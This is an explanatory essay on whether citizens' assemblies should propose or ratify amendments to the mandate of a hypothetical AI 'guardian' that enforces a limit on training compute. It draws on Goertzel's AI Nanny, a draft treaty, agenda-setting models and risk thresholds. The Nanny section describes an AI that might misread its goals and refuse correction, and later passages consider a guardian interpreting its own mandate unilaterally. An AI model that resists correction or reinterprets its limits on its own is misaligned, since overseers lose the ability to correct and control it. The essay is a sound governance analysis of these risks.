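# Citizens' assemblies as proposers of amendments to AI-enforced technology limits

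## What an AI that enforces technology limits is, and what a citizens' assembly does

Some writers on the risks of advanced technology have imagined an artificial intelligence with standing authority to stop people from developing certain dangerous technologies. Such a system can be called a guardian, and its mandate is the written rules on what it must prevent and what it may do to prevent it. Those rules may be too strict, too loose or mistaken, so somebody needs a way to change them. A change to the mandate is an amendment. An amendment that loosens or lifts a limit is a relaxation, and one that adds a limit or makes one stricter is a tightening. One body that could propose amendments is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations.

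Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme that combines an AI guardian with a citizens' assembly. AI researchers and futurists have written about guardians with little attention to institutions. Political scientists and practitioners have written about assemblies, mostly on matters such as abortion, urban planning and climate policy. Any claim about how an assembly would work with a guardian must therefore be inferred from cases on other subjects.

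### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched an early version of a guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He worried that advancing technology lets small groups do ever more damage with less money and skill, while governments are too slow to keep watch. He proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which machines far smarter than people transform the world, until people had worked out how to go through it safely.

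Goertzel gave the system seven preprogrammed goals. Two strongly inhibit it from modifying its own goals and from rapidly changing its own intelligence. A third requires it to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. The system must also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It limits technology because it must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. Goertzel did not list forbidden technologies, so the system would have to decide for itself what counts as a threat.

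The remaining two goals give people a say. The system would have a strong inhibition against actions whose results "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew of them beforehand, and a mandate to stay open-minded when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggest that it has misread its goals. Goertzel named no body to speak for people under either goal. The system would have to predict, without a vote, what people would oppose, and Goertzel gave no figure for a strong majority. It would also decide, in practice, who counts as thoughtful and whether they have a point. The mandate to stay open-minded would apply if the system had misunderstood a good instruction, but if the instruction itself was bad, the system would still be inhibited from changing its goals.

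Goertzel anticipated much of this. One objection was that the system might come to interpret imprecise goals in ways its makers never intended, and then refuse correction. Goertzel granted that the problem has no perfect solution and that the system might misread even the instruction to be open-minded. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it. The exchange closest to a real amendment concerns whether everyone must wait out the remaining 180 years if researchers learn after 20 how to build a safe superintelligence. Goertzel answered yes and recommended patience. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later journal version, also allows for a system that delays the Singularity forever, which would remove the end date.

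No such system exists today. In 2011, Goertzel thought that building one that year was almost surely impossible, but that a couple of decades of concerted work might do it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a trustworthy superintelligence. If they are right, a Nanny could not provide much of the extra time Goertzel wanted from it. People who draft actual limits on AI propose other tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposed international agreements, and lists measures such as inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, chip registries and satellites, but not an AI with its own authority.

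### A ceiling on computing power

Goertzel's Nanny has too many duties to be a good test case. A simpler AI would enforce only a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

The rule is modeled on a real proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. States that joined would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which are standard AI chips, cost about $500,000 together in 2025 and would need roughly two years to do that much computation. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about four times as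 much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they used computation as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and their draft has states enforce it. If a guardian enforced the same 10²⁴ ceiling instead, a group of medical researchers and AI companies that wanted it raised tenfold, to 10²⁵, would need to know whom to ask.

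They are not the only people who might want a change. People who fear AI would want amendments to lower the limit, because a fixed number permits more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that pace, after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what once took 81 times as much. This is one reason why the draft treaty restricts research on algorithms too. In practice, the difficulty of detecting violations restricts how low the limit can go. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably pick out data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones, so hidden facilities get harder to find as the limit falls.

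### Four powers over the mandate

Power over such a ceiling has four parts. The proposer puts an amendment forward but cannot adopt it. The ratifier, which may be a body or a whole electorate, makes the amendment binding by approving it. Someone must interpret the mandate by deciding what its words cover in a case nobody foresaw, and someone must enforce it. Scholars of constitutions routinely keep these parts separate. Constitute's *Constitution amendment procedure*, part of a survey for comparing national constitutions, treats who may propose an amendment and who approves it as separate questions, and interpretation by courts as a different subject.

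Goertzel's sketch and the draft treaty place the four powers in very different hands.

| Power | Goertzel's AI Nanny | Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Nobody, for the goals themselves; people may suggest that the AI has misread them | The Executive Council (at first the United States and China); a technical body for thresholds and definitions |
| Ratifying | Nobody | The Executive Council, by consensus; either member can veto the technical body |
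| Interpreting | The AI | The Executive Council, when parties disagree |
| Enforcing | The AI | The member states |

Other countries that join the treaty may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. The head of the technical body can change the ceiling immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change can stand for thirty days, after which the Council must approve it. This power suits tightening the limit, but it is hard to see how anyone would use it to let medical researchers train a bigger model.

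The power to interpret a limit needs the most scrutiny, because whoever holds it can move the limit without an amendment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether a threshold should count only a model's initial training or also the computing power used to refine and run it later. A company that uses 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for initial training and 0.3 × 10²⁴ for refinement is under the ceiling on the first reading and over it on the second. A guardian that settled such questions alone could undo much of what any proposer achieved, unless a ratified amendment could overrule its reading.

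### Why the right to propose matters

A body can have considerable power without a final vote, as Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They modelled an agency, such as a school district, that alone may put a budget to local voters. If the voters reject it, spending drops to a fallback level fixed by law. The agency wants as much money as it can get, so it asks for the largest sum that a majority still prefers to the fallback. That sum can be far more than the majority would have chosen, and it rises as the fallback gets worse for voters.

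The same logic applies to the ceiling. Suppose the deciding voter among the ratifiers thinks 10²⁵ FLOP is right, and dislikes a ceiling ten times too high as much as one ten times too low. If the ceiling is now 10²⁴, a proposer that wants the highest possible limit can propose just under 10²⁶ and win. A proposer that prefers the current ceiling can keep it by proposing nothing, even though most ratifiers want it higher. The same voters therefore end up with limits almost a hundredfold apart, depending on who makes the proposals. A stricter existing ceiling lets the first proposer win an even higher one. If the ceiling were now 10²³, that proposer could get nearly 10²⁷.

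Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the proposer make a series of offers to voters who anticipate them. The proposer still gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, and the paper calls her "effectively a dictator". The result holds in what the paper calls rich policy spaces, roughly those where proposals can differ in many respects at once. A single number probably does not qualify, but a mandate with exemptions, definitions and inspection rules comes much closer.

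An assembly's power would depend heavily on whether it was the only proposer or one of several. If others could propose rival amendments, voters who disliked the assembly's could hold out for a better one. According to ConstitutionNet's *Authority to initiate constitutional amendment procedure*, many national constitutions let the executive as well as the legislature initiate an amendment, and some let a set number of citizens do so.

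The ratifier's voting rule also matters. Many constitutions require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, and Böckenförde (2017), in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, reports that three-fifths and two-thirds are the most common. In the example, a two-thirds rule would constrain the proposer that wants the highest limit, because the deciding voter would then be someone more attached to the existing limit. Böckenförde warns that a very high threshold lets a small group block needed changes.

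### How a citizens' assembly works

An assembly chooses its members by sortition, which means selecting people for a public task by lottery. Ancient Athens chose officials this way. The modern revival of sortition began in the 1980s, and an database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, listed 733 assemblies and similar bodies by October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Ireland and British Columbia have held referendums on assembly recommendations, and a Global Assembly tried the method across borders in 2021. DemocracyNext is a research institute that promotes assemblies, and its guide describes good practice, which real assemblies follow to varying degrees.

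A commissioner, usually a public authority, starts the process by setting the question. In the example, it might ask whether the ceiling should rise to 10²⁵, or what would have to be true before anyone raised it. If an assembly answers only the questions it receives, it shares the power to propose amendments with whoever asks them.

Organisers then send invitations to between 2,000 and 30,000 people picked at random (DemocracyNext, *Before the Assembly*, the planning chapter of the guide). The people who accept are not typical of the population, partly because college graduates accept more often than others (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). The organisers therefore hold a second lottery among the volunteers, adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. This is called stratified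 selection, and in practice it works through quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Quotas give volunteers from groups that are underrepresented in the pool a much better chance of a seat than volunteers from overrepresented ones, which conflicts with the idea that everyone should have an equal chance. For one panel, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so an even lottery would have given each of them a 6.4% chance. The selection method then in common use gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%. Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that meets the same quotas while making the lowest chance as high as possible, which for this panel was 2.6%.

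No algorithm can correct an imbalance in a trait that nobody set a quota for. *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* gives the example of quotas for women alone, which can leave a panel short of black women if white women accept invitations more readily. Each further quota, however, makes the group harder to assemble. For an assembly on AI, the worry is that people who give up several weekends to discuss a training ceiling already hold strong views about it. Organisers sometimes add a quota for attitudes to the question, which would help here.

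Next, to inform the members, a group of specialists with differing views prepares 50 to 200 pages of briefing and a list of speakers. Members question these speakers and can call others. Experts provide evidence but cannot vote. DemocracyNext treats four full days as the minimum for the whole process. Many national assemblies have run for 15 to 25 days over several months, and those in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185 members.

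Members then deliberate, mostly in small groups with trained facilitators. The guide's glossary defines deliberation as weighing evidence and other people's views to find common ground, and distinguishes it from debate, where people try to win, and bargaining, where they trade concessions. Members draft recommendations, usually in their own words, revise them several times and vote on each one. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold at 75–80% support. That is higher than most constitutions require for ratification, and it would favour the existing ceiling, because a recommendation to raise it would be left out of the final report if only 70 of 100 members supported it.

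A referendum, by contrast, puts a question to every voter, few of whom will have spent days studying it. A parliament consists of elected politicians, who must consider their parties and the next election. Members of an expert panel are chosen for what they already know. A deliberative poll is more like a citizens' assembly. It measures how a random sample's opinions shift after briefing and discussion, but it doesn't ask the sample for a joint proposal.

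At the end, the members hand their report to the commissioner. It is good practice for the commissioner to promise beforehand to act on the recommendations or at least to respond to them, which is a much weaker commitment.

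## The case for letting an assembly propose amendments

In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. But polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Nobody could use these answers to decide whether a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP should rise to 10²⁵, or for whom. Supporters of assemblies want ordinary people to study the question and then write proposals themselves. DemocracyNext argues that technology companies, experts and politicians cannot settle such questions alone. Some arguments for assemblies support only a right to propose amendments, while others would also let an assembly ratify them.

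### A race that looks like a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, ask why AI companies keep racing when their leaders say the race may be too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But the companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between companies.

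People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable of Rousseau's. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he leaves only if he expects the others to leave. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country gets by racing on.

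Landemore and Tang describe the payoffs in words. The numbers below are illustrative, with State A's payoff first.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best by matching what it expects B to do. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. If B holds back with probability p, A expects 4p + (1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Swapping the 4s and the 3s turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then gives A one point more whatever p is, so no evidence about B's intentions would change A's choice.

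Landemore and Tang therefore want to give each side assurance about the other, which they think requires verification and a witness all parties find credible. Amodei and Altman started on verification by promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang favour a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Governments might believe it because it would belong to none of them.

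A guardian would already provide much of this assurance, since no state would need to fear that a rival was secretly training above the ceiling. States would instead worry about the motives behind amendments. If the United States proposed raising the ceiling to 10²⁵, Chinese officials might suspect that American companies had the chips ready and would pull ahead as soon as the limit rose. They would have less reason to suspect the same proposal if it came from an independent assembly. This is a reason to let the assembly propose amendments, but not to let it ratify them. The assembly can be credible without having the final vote, and states that distrust each other would probably insist on being able to block a change.

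The argument depends on the payoffs. Hendrix quotes President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September 2026, as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this prefers its own lead to a shared slowdown, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, A may need very good evidence to justify holding back. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 1, A should hold back only if p is above six-sevenths.

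*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), published eight days before the essay with Landemore, put more weight on binding rules. Tang argued that voluntary pledges fail because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang's precedent was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies switched refrigerants only once the treaty set a date for phasing out the old ones. A guardian would supply the binding rule, and the assembly would make changes to that rule easier to trust.

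### Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) contains the closest published design to an assembly that amends an AI's rules. The rules are constitutions, which set out the values and directives an AI company wants its models to follow. Anthropic has one for its Claude models, and no democratic body formally oversaw its writing. Frazier thinks Congress is poorly suited to the job, partly because so many Americans would reject whatever it decided. Private substitutes have disappointed too. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but turnout was too low. Its parent company, Meta, later created an Oversight Board of lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures, who have no direct connection to users.

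Frazier would give the task to a People's AI Constitution Council. A lottery would pick 100 people who together represent the country, and they would serve for two years. Before their term, they would spend three months learning how AI works and then how constitutions shape it. DemocracyNext's minimum for a whole assembly is four days. Experts in government and industry would compile the training material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would probably help vet it.

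The Council would then select three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, nonprofits, university programmes or members of the public who had gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would check the drafts for missing parts and undue risks and evaluate how models trained on each constitution perform, but it would have no vote. The three constitutions would stand for two years, though CAISI could convene the Council and suggest amendments if rapid AI progress made one of them inadequate. Each later Council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions it inherited.

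The federal government would require the models it buys to follow one of the three constitutions, but companies could still sell models trained on other rules to other customers. Frazier expects few companies to give up such lucrative government business, and expects large private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

Of the four powers, Frazier's Council mainly has the power to ratify. Other people write the drafts, and the Council chooses three of them to become the standard. Its members can change the wording only when they amend a constitution already in place. Romer and Rosenthal's work on school budgets suggests that if AI companies wrote all the serious drafts, the Council could do no better than the one it disliked least. Public submissions reduce this danger, but a well-funded campaign could collect 100,000 signatures much more easily than a few medical researchers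 could.

The design would need large changes before it could govern the computing ceiling. A company has to follow only one of the three constitutions, so the most permissive one sets the real standard. If the Council approved ceilings of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, every company that wanted to train a large model would choose 10²⁶. Federal contracts are also a weak way to enforce the ceiling, because a company that exceeded it would lose sales but keep the dangerous model. A guardian would bind everyone, which makes it harder to justify a council drawn from one country. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly instead.

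Frazier might not want a ceiling at all. He argues that legislators should regulate outcomes and pay less attention to a model's attributes, such as its number of parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The computation used in training is a similar attribute. A council that took this advice might propose replacing the ceiling with a test of what a model can do, but nobody could run the test until the model existed.

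### Members who need no votes or donations

Any company that wants a higher ceiling will try to influence whoever can propose one. Politicians are exposed to this pressure because they need money for campaigns. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argued on the Denizen podcast that random selection removes many of the incentives that come with elections. Assembly members cannot be re-elected, so they have no campaigns to finance and lobbyists have less to offer them.

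The pressure on politicians may also grow. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay on government by lottery, responds to a warning from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that once AI can replace human labour, powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else, much as rulers with oil revenue can ignore their citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have a strong reason to give them the ceiling they wanted.

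An assembly can still be captured, for instance through its briefing material or through job offers to its members. Lobbyists have far more time to reach someone who serves for two years on Frazier's Council than someone who serves for four days. A high voting threshold makes it hard for companies to get the ceiling raised but easy for them to block a cut. If an assembly of 100 needs 75 votes to make a recommendation, a company would have to win over 75 members to get a recommendation to raise the ceiling to 10²⁵, but only 26 to block a recommendation to lower it to 10²³.

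Assemblies' resistance to capture is a reason to let them ratify amendments as well as propose them, since lobbyists have even more to gain by influencing whoever has the final vote. But if the same people did both, a company would need to capture only one group, so a second lottery could choose a separate assembly to ratify.

### Rewards thirty years later

Voters cannot punish assembly members who decide badly, because the members are not elected. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John proposes a delayed reward instead. John's "futures assembly" would have 100 to 600 members, chosen by lottery to look after the interests of future generations. They would serve a single term of three to five years on a salary like a national legislator's. About thirty years later, auditors would set each member's pension bonus based on how well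 they had served future people.

The auditors might be careless or short-sighted themselves, so in John's preferred version they are the members of a later assembly. Each assembly judges the one that sat thirty years before it and is judged by the one that sits thirty years after it, partly on whether it judged its predecessor fairly. Members today therefore have a reason to care what people will think in sixty years as well as in thirty, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

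In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when this chain can hold. The key condition is γ < 1 − δ. Here γ is the satisfaction auditors get from giving their predecessors a dollar, as a fraction of what they would get from a dollar of their own. δ is the fraction of its value a dollar loses because it arrives thirty years late and might not arrive at all. If the condition fails, auditors would rather hand out an undeserved bonus than protect their own. For example, someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values a dollar due in thirty years at about 21 cents, so γ must be below 0.21. If there is also a 1% chance each year that the government abolishes the scheme, the limit falls to about 0.16. John thinks people generally value their own money at least several times as much as a stranger's, which would put γ in roughly the right range.

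Even then, the mathematics also permits a corrupt chain in which every assembly rewards the previous one regardless of what it did. John expects this to be rare, because people would repeal an assembly that ignored its purpose, and its members would then lose their bonuses. John acknowledges that nobody has tried such a scheme.

Basing the bonus on results would encourage members to take catastrophic risks. Suppose that raising the ceiling to 10²⁵ has a 99% chance of bringing medical advances and a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Auditors could review the decision only if humanity survived, so they would always find that it had turned out well and never withhold the bonus. John leaves open whether auditors should judge decisions by their results or by what members knew at the time. For a guardian's mandate, judging by what members knew seems clearly better, because auditors could then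 ask whether a 1% risk had been too high.

John would give the assembly mostly advisory powers. Governments often repeal institutions that represent the future because these have too much formal power, so a weaker body may last longer. A distant bonus will motivate members only if they expect the assembly to last. John lists stronger powers that a futures assembly might gain later, including the power to put a bill before a legislature and force a vote. That power amounts to a right to propose, but John's reasoning doesn't support a right to ratify. If the guardian's mandate protected the assembly from repeal, a powerful assembly would be more likely to last, but a corrupt one would also be harder to remove.

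John requires a supermajority in two successive assemblies to change the assembly's own most important rules, such as how it calculates bonuses, and the change takes effect only when a third assembly takes office. If the same procedure applied to the ceiling and terms lasted three years, an amendment would take effect three to six years after the first vote. That delay could be a sensible precaution before loosening the ceiling, but it would be dangerous before tightening it, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

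### The argument from cognitive diversity

Landemore has also argued, most fully in *Democratic Reason* (2013), that large and inclusive groups can make better decisions than small groups of experts. Her reason is cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions. A lottery brings this diversity into an assembly by drawing members from the whole population.

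She draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Each person in their model starts from some solution to a problem, moves to a better one if they can find it, and stops when they cannot. Everybody agrees on which solutions are better. Nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point, but someone in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. Under these conditions, a large enough group picked at random does better than a group of the same size made up of the best individuals, provided both are drawn from a large enough pool.

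An amendment to the ceiling could work this way, because there is more to change than the number. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, wants AI that is known to be safe, such as translation, to keep accelerating, while computing power moves away from systems that nobody understands. In that spirit, an assembly could exempt medical models alone. Suppose everyone agrees that the following drafts run from worst to best:

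1. Keep the ceiling at 10²⁴.
2. Raise it to 10²⁵ for everyone.
3. Raise it to 10²⁵ for medical models only.
4. Raise it to 10²⁵ for medical models only, with inspectors in the data centre.

An AI expert who starts from draft 1 or 2 thinks of the medical exemption and stops at draft 3. A hospital administrator cannot improve the first two drafts, but knows from experience that people abuse exemptions, and can therefore get from draft 3 to draft 4. Averaged over all four starting points, the expert reaches a rank of 3.25 and the administrator 2.75. Yet ten such experts starting from draft 1 would stop at draft 3, while a group that included both experts and administrators would reach draft 4.

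The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. In a very large pool, the best individuals are all copies of the single best problem-solver, so a group of them does no better than one of them alone. The random group is large enough to contain every kind of person, including the best. The theorem therefore compares one kind of person with all kinds together, after assuming that all kinds together never get stuck. Random groups also beat groups of top performers in Hong and Page's computer simulations, but Thompson attributed that result to randomness rather than diversity.

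In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Singer replied to the point about the simulations by defending diversity as the explanation for their results, but Thompson's point about the proof still holds. Real experts are not copies of one another, so the theorem cannot show that 100 people chosen by lottery would write a better amendment than a panel of 20 AI researchers with different specialities.

A weaker argument does not depend on the theorem. People with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and outsiders sometimes notice them. This is enough to support Landemore's call, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, for "a wider range of minds to catch what a narrower one would miss". An assembly also questions experts before it writes anything, so it can start from their best draft. But its members can improve a draft only if they can recognise an improvement, which is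 harder when the draft concerns a training run than when it concerns an exemption that people might abuse.

Both versions of the argument are about finding good proposals, so they support a right to propose. They are of little use for the final vote, when people may disagree about what counts as better. If half the members would accept some extra risk for new cures and the other half would not, no draft is best for everyone. Defenders of lay voting often rely instead on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns how reliable majorities are.

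### From proposing to ratifying

Taiwan has used an assembly much as a split between proposer and ratifier would require. Tang has described an assembly that met in 44 rooms and used an AI model to combine the rooms' proposals into one package. The package won the agreement of 85% of members, and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties then supported it in the legislature. Impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, though it is unclear from this figure alone how much of the drop the assembly's ideas caused. Tang adds that Taiwan now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and draws on people harmed by that kind of AI. This is harder to do for a ceiling on training, because no one has yet suffered the worst harm it guards against.

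Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for a worldwide process in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore's 2026 plan for a global AI constitution would let an assembly do more than propose, since a final worldwide assembly could "ratify, amend or supersede" the drafts from earlier rounds of consultation. But she compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which many governments violate. An assembly that ratified an amendment to a guardian's mandate would have far more power, because the guardian would begin to enforce the new limit immediately. Her plan therefore does not imply that she would let an assembly ratify such an amendment.

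The most direct argument for ratification is democratic. One Project wants the public to set the direction of AI and the people who build it to answer to the public. On that view, the public should make the final decision on a limit that binds everyone, but an assembly of 100 is only a small sample of the public. The same principle could equally justify a referendum, and Landemore would ideally combine assemblies with referendums. The assembly would then write the amendment that raises the ceiling to 10²⁵, and everyone else would vote on it.

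## The case for limiting the assembly to values and review

Whoever writes an amendment to raise the ceiling has to judge how much danger people should accept in return for new medicines, and how much danger a larger training run would create. Assembly members are as entitled as anyone to say what danger is acceptable, but few could estimate the danger itself. A middle position would therefore ask the assembly for value judgements, leave the technical ones to experts, and bring the assembly back later to review how everyone behaved.

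### Four tasks

Xiyue (2026) makes the clearest version of this case in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI governance in general. Xiyue distinguishes four tasks that an assembly might receive. The examples in the last column, which are not Xiyue's, apply these tasks to the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Task | Who should do it | Example |
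|---|---|---|
| Stating values and tolerable risk | An assembly | What chance of catastrophe is worth taking for new medicines? |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Experts | Why did a model trained below the ceiling start breaking into other computers? |
| Choosing an emergency response | Officials, within limits an assembly helped to set beforehand | Should the ceiling drop tonight? |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly | Did the people who lowered it follow the rules? |

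Stating values means deliberating about what a society wants and what it will risk to get it. This rarely has to happen quickly, so an assembly can take months without doing harm. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members started from a long-term emissions target and worked out policies to meet it while discussing who should bear the burden. The example supports a broader role than Xiyue proposes, because the members wrote policies as well as stating values.

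If a model starts breaking into other computers, someone has to find out why within hours or days, using specialist knowledge that most assembly members lack. Briefing a hundred people could also spread details that help others cause harm. A checklist from the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that some issues may need only technical knowledge, and recommends public deliberation where practical experience would also help.

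An emergency also calls for speed, but officials who act fast can abuse their powers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on human extinction, points out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and that its provisions still underpinned American surveillance two decades later. It also cites a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. A threat of extinction could justify far more drastic measures.

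Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set limits on emergency orders in advance. The assembly might decide that an emergency order can only lower the ceiling, lapses after thirty days unless approved, and can never permit searches of private homes. Such limits would matter even more for a guardian than for officials, because a guardian could act before anyone had time to object.

An assembly reviewing an institution decides whether it kept to norms that people already accept, which again requires judgement more than technical skill. If the guardian had counted refinement towards the ceiling and so shut down a company, an assembly could ask whether the people who ratified the ceiling would have expected that reading. Review works best against a guardian that is too strict or abuses its powers, because people can still reverse the decision, but it is of little use against one that permits a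 catastrophe.

### A threshold for acceptable risk

Some simple arithmetic makes the division between values and facts exact. Let B be the benefit of lifting a limit if all goes well, L the loss in a catastrophe, and p the probability of that catastrophe. If keeping the limit counts as zero, lifting it has an expected value of

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). This is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which lifting the limit is still worthwhile. The assembly would judge B and L, and experts would estimate p. Only the ratio of L to B affects the threshold, so members would not have to put a price on a life or a cure. They would have to say how many times greater the loss would be than the benefit.

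Suppose they say 999 times. With B = 1 and L = 999, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Suppose also that expert estimates of p range from 0.01% to 5%.

| Estimate of p | Expected value of lifting the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | −9 |
| 5% | −49 |

The members have fully settled their values, but the decision still depends on which expert is right. They should lift the limit if the most optimistic expert's figure is correct, but lifting it would be a terrible bet if the most pessimistic expert's figure is.

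With some other values of L, the experts' disagreement would not matter. If L were below 19, the threshold would be above 5%, and lifting the limit would be justified even on the most pessimistic estimate. If L were above 9,999, the threshold would be below 0.01%, and keeping the limit would be justified even on the most optimistic estimate.

An assembly could easily end up at the high end. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse an outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should start to worry about it. The paper also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that the claim of a large enough disaster would then justify forbidding almost anything. If members counted everyone who might ever live, they might set L at a billion times B. The threshold would then be about one in a billion. No expert could show that a training run was that safe, so the ceiling would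 stay forever, whatever the experts learned. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent solution to this problem, but they suggest a simple plausibility test to screen out far-fetched risks.

AI companies seldom state a tolerable probability of catastrophe. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Many also consider only the risk a model adds to a baseline, and their baselines differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it decides what risk to tolerate, having found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable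 risk.

Someone could accept Xiyue's division of labour and still want the third party that judges B and L to be elected politicians rather than an assembly. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed missing risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. It concluded that decisions about what risks to accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. This alternative is weaker for a guardian that binds every country, because there is no world parliament to make those judgments.

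### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Real forecasts fall on both sides of the 0.1% line too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if rapidly.

The variable p should measure only the risk that raising the limit adds, so neither number is quite p. Going from slow to rapid progress adds about 0.92 percentage points of risk. If raising the limit to 10²⁵ accounted for a tenth of that difference, p would be about 0.09% and the amendment would be just worthwhile, but at a fifth, p would be about 0.18% and the amendment would fail. The result also depends on the period. The two forecasts for 2100 are 2% and 10%, so even a tenth of the difference would be 0.8%, eight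 times the threshold.

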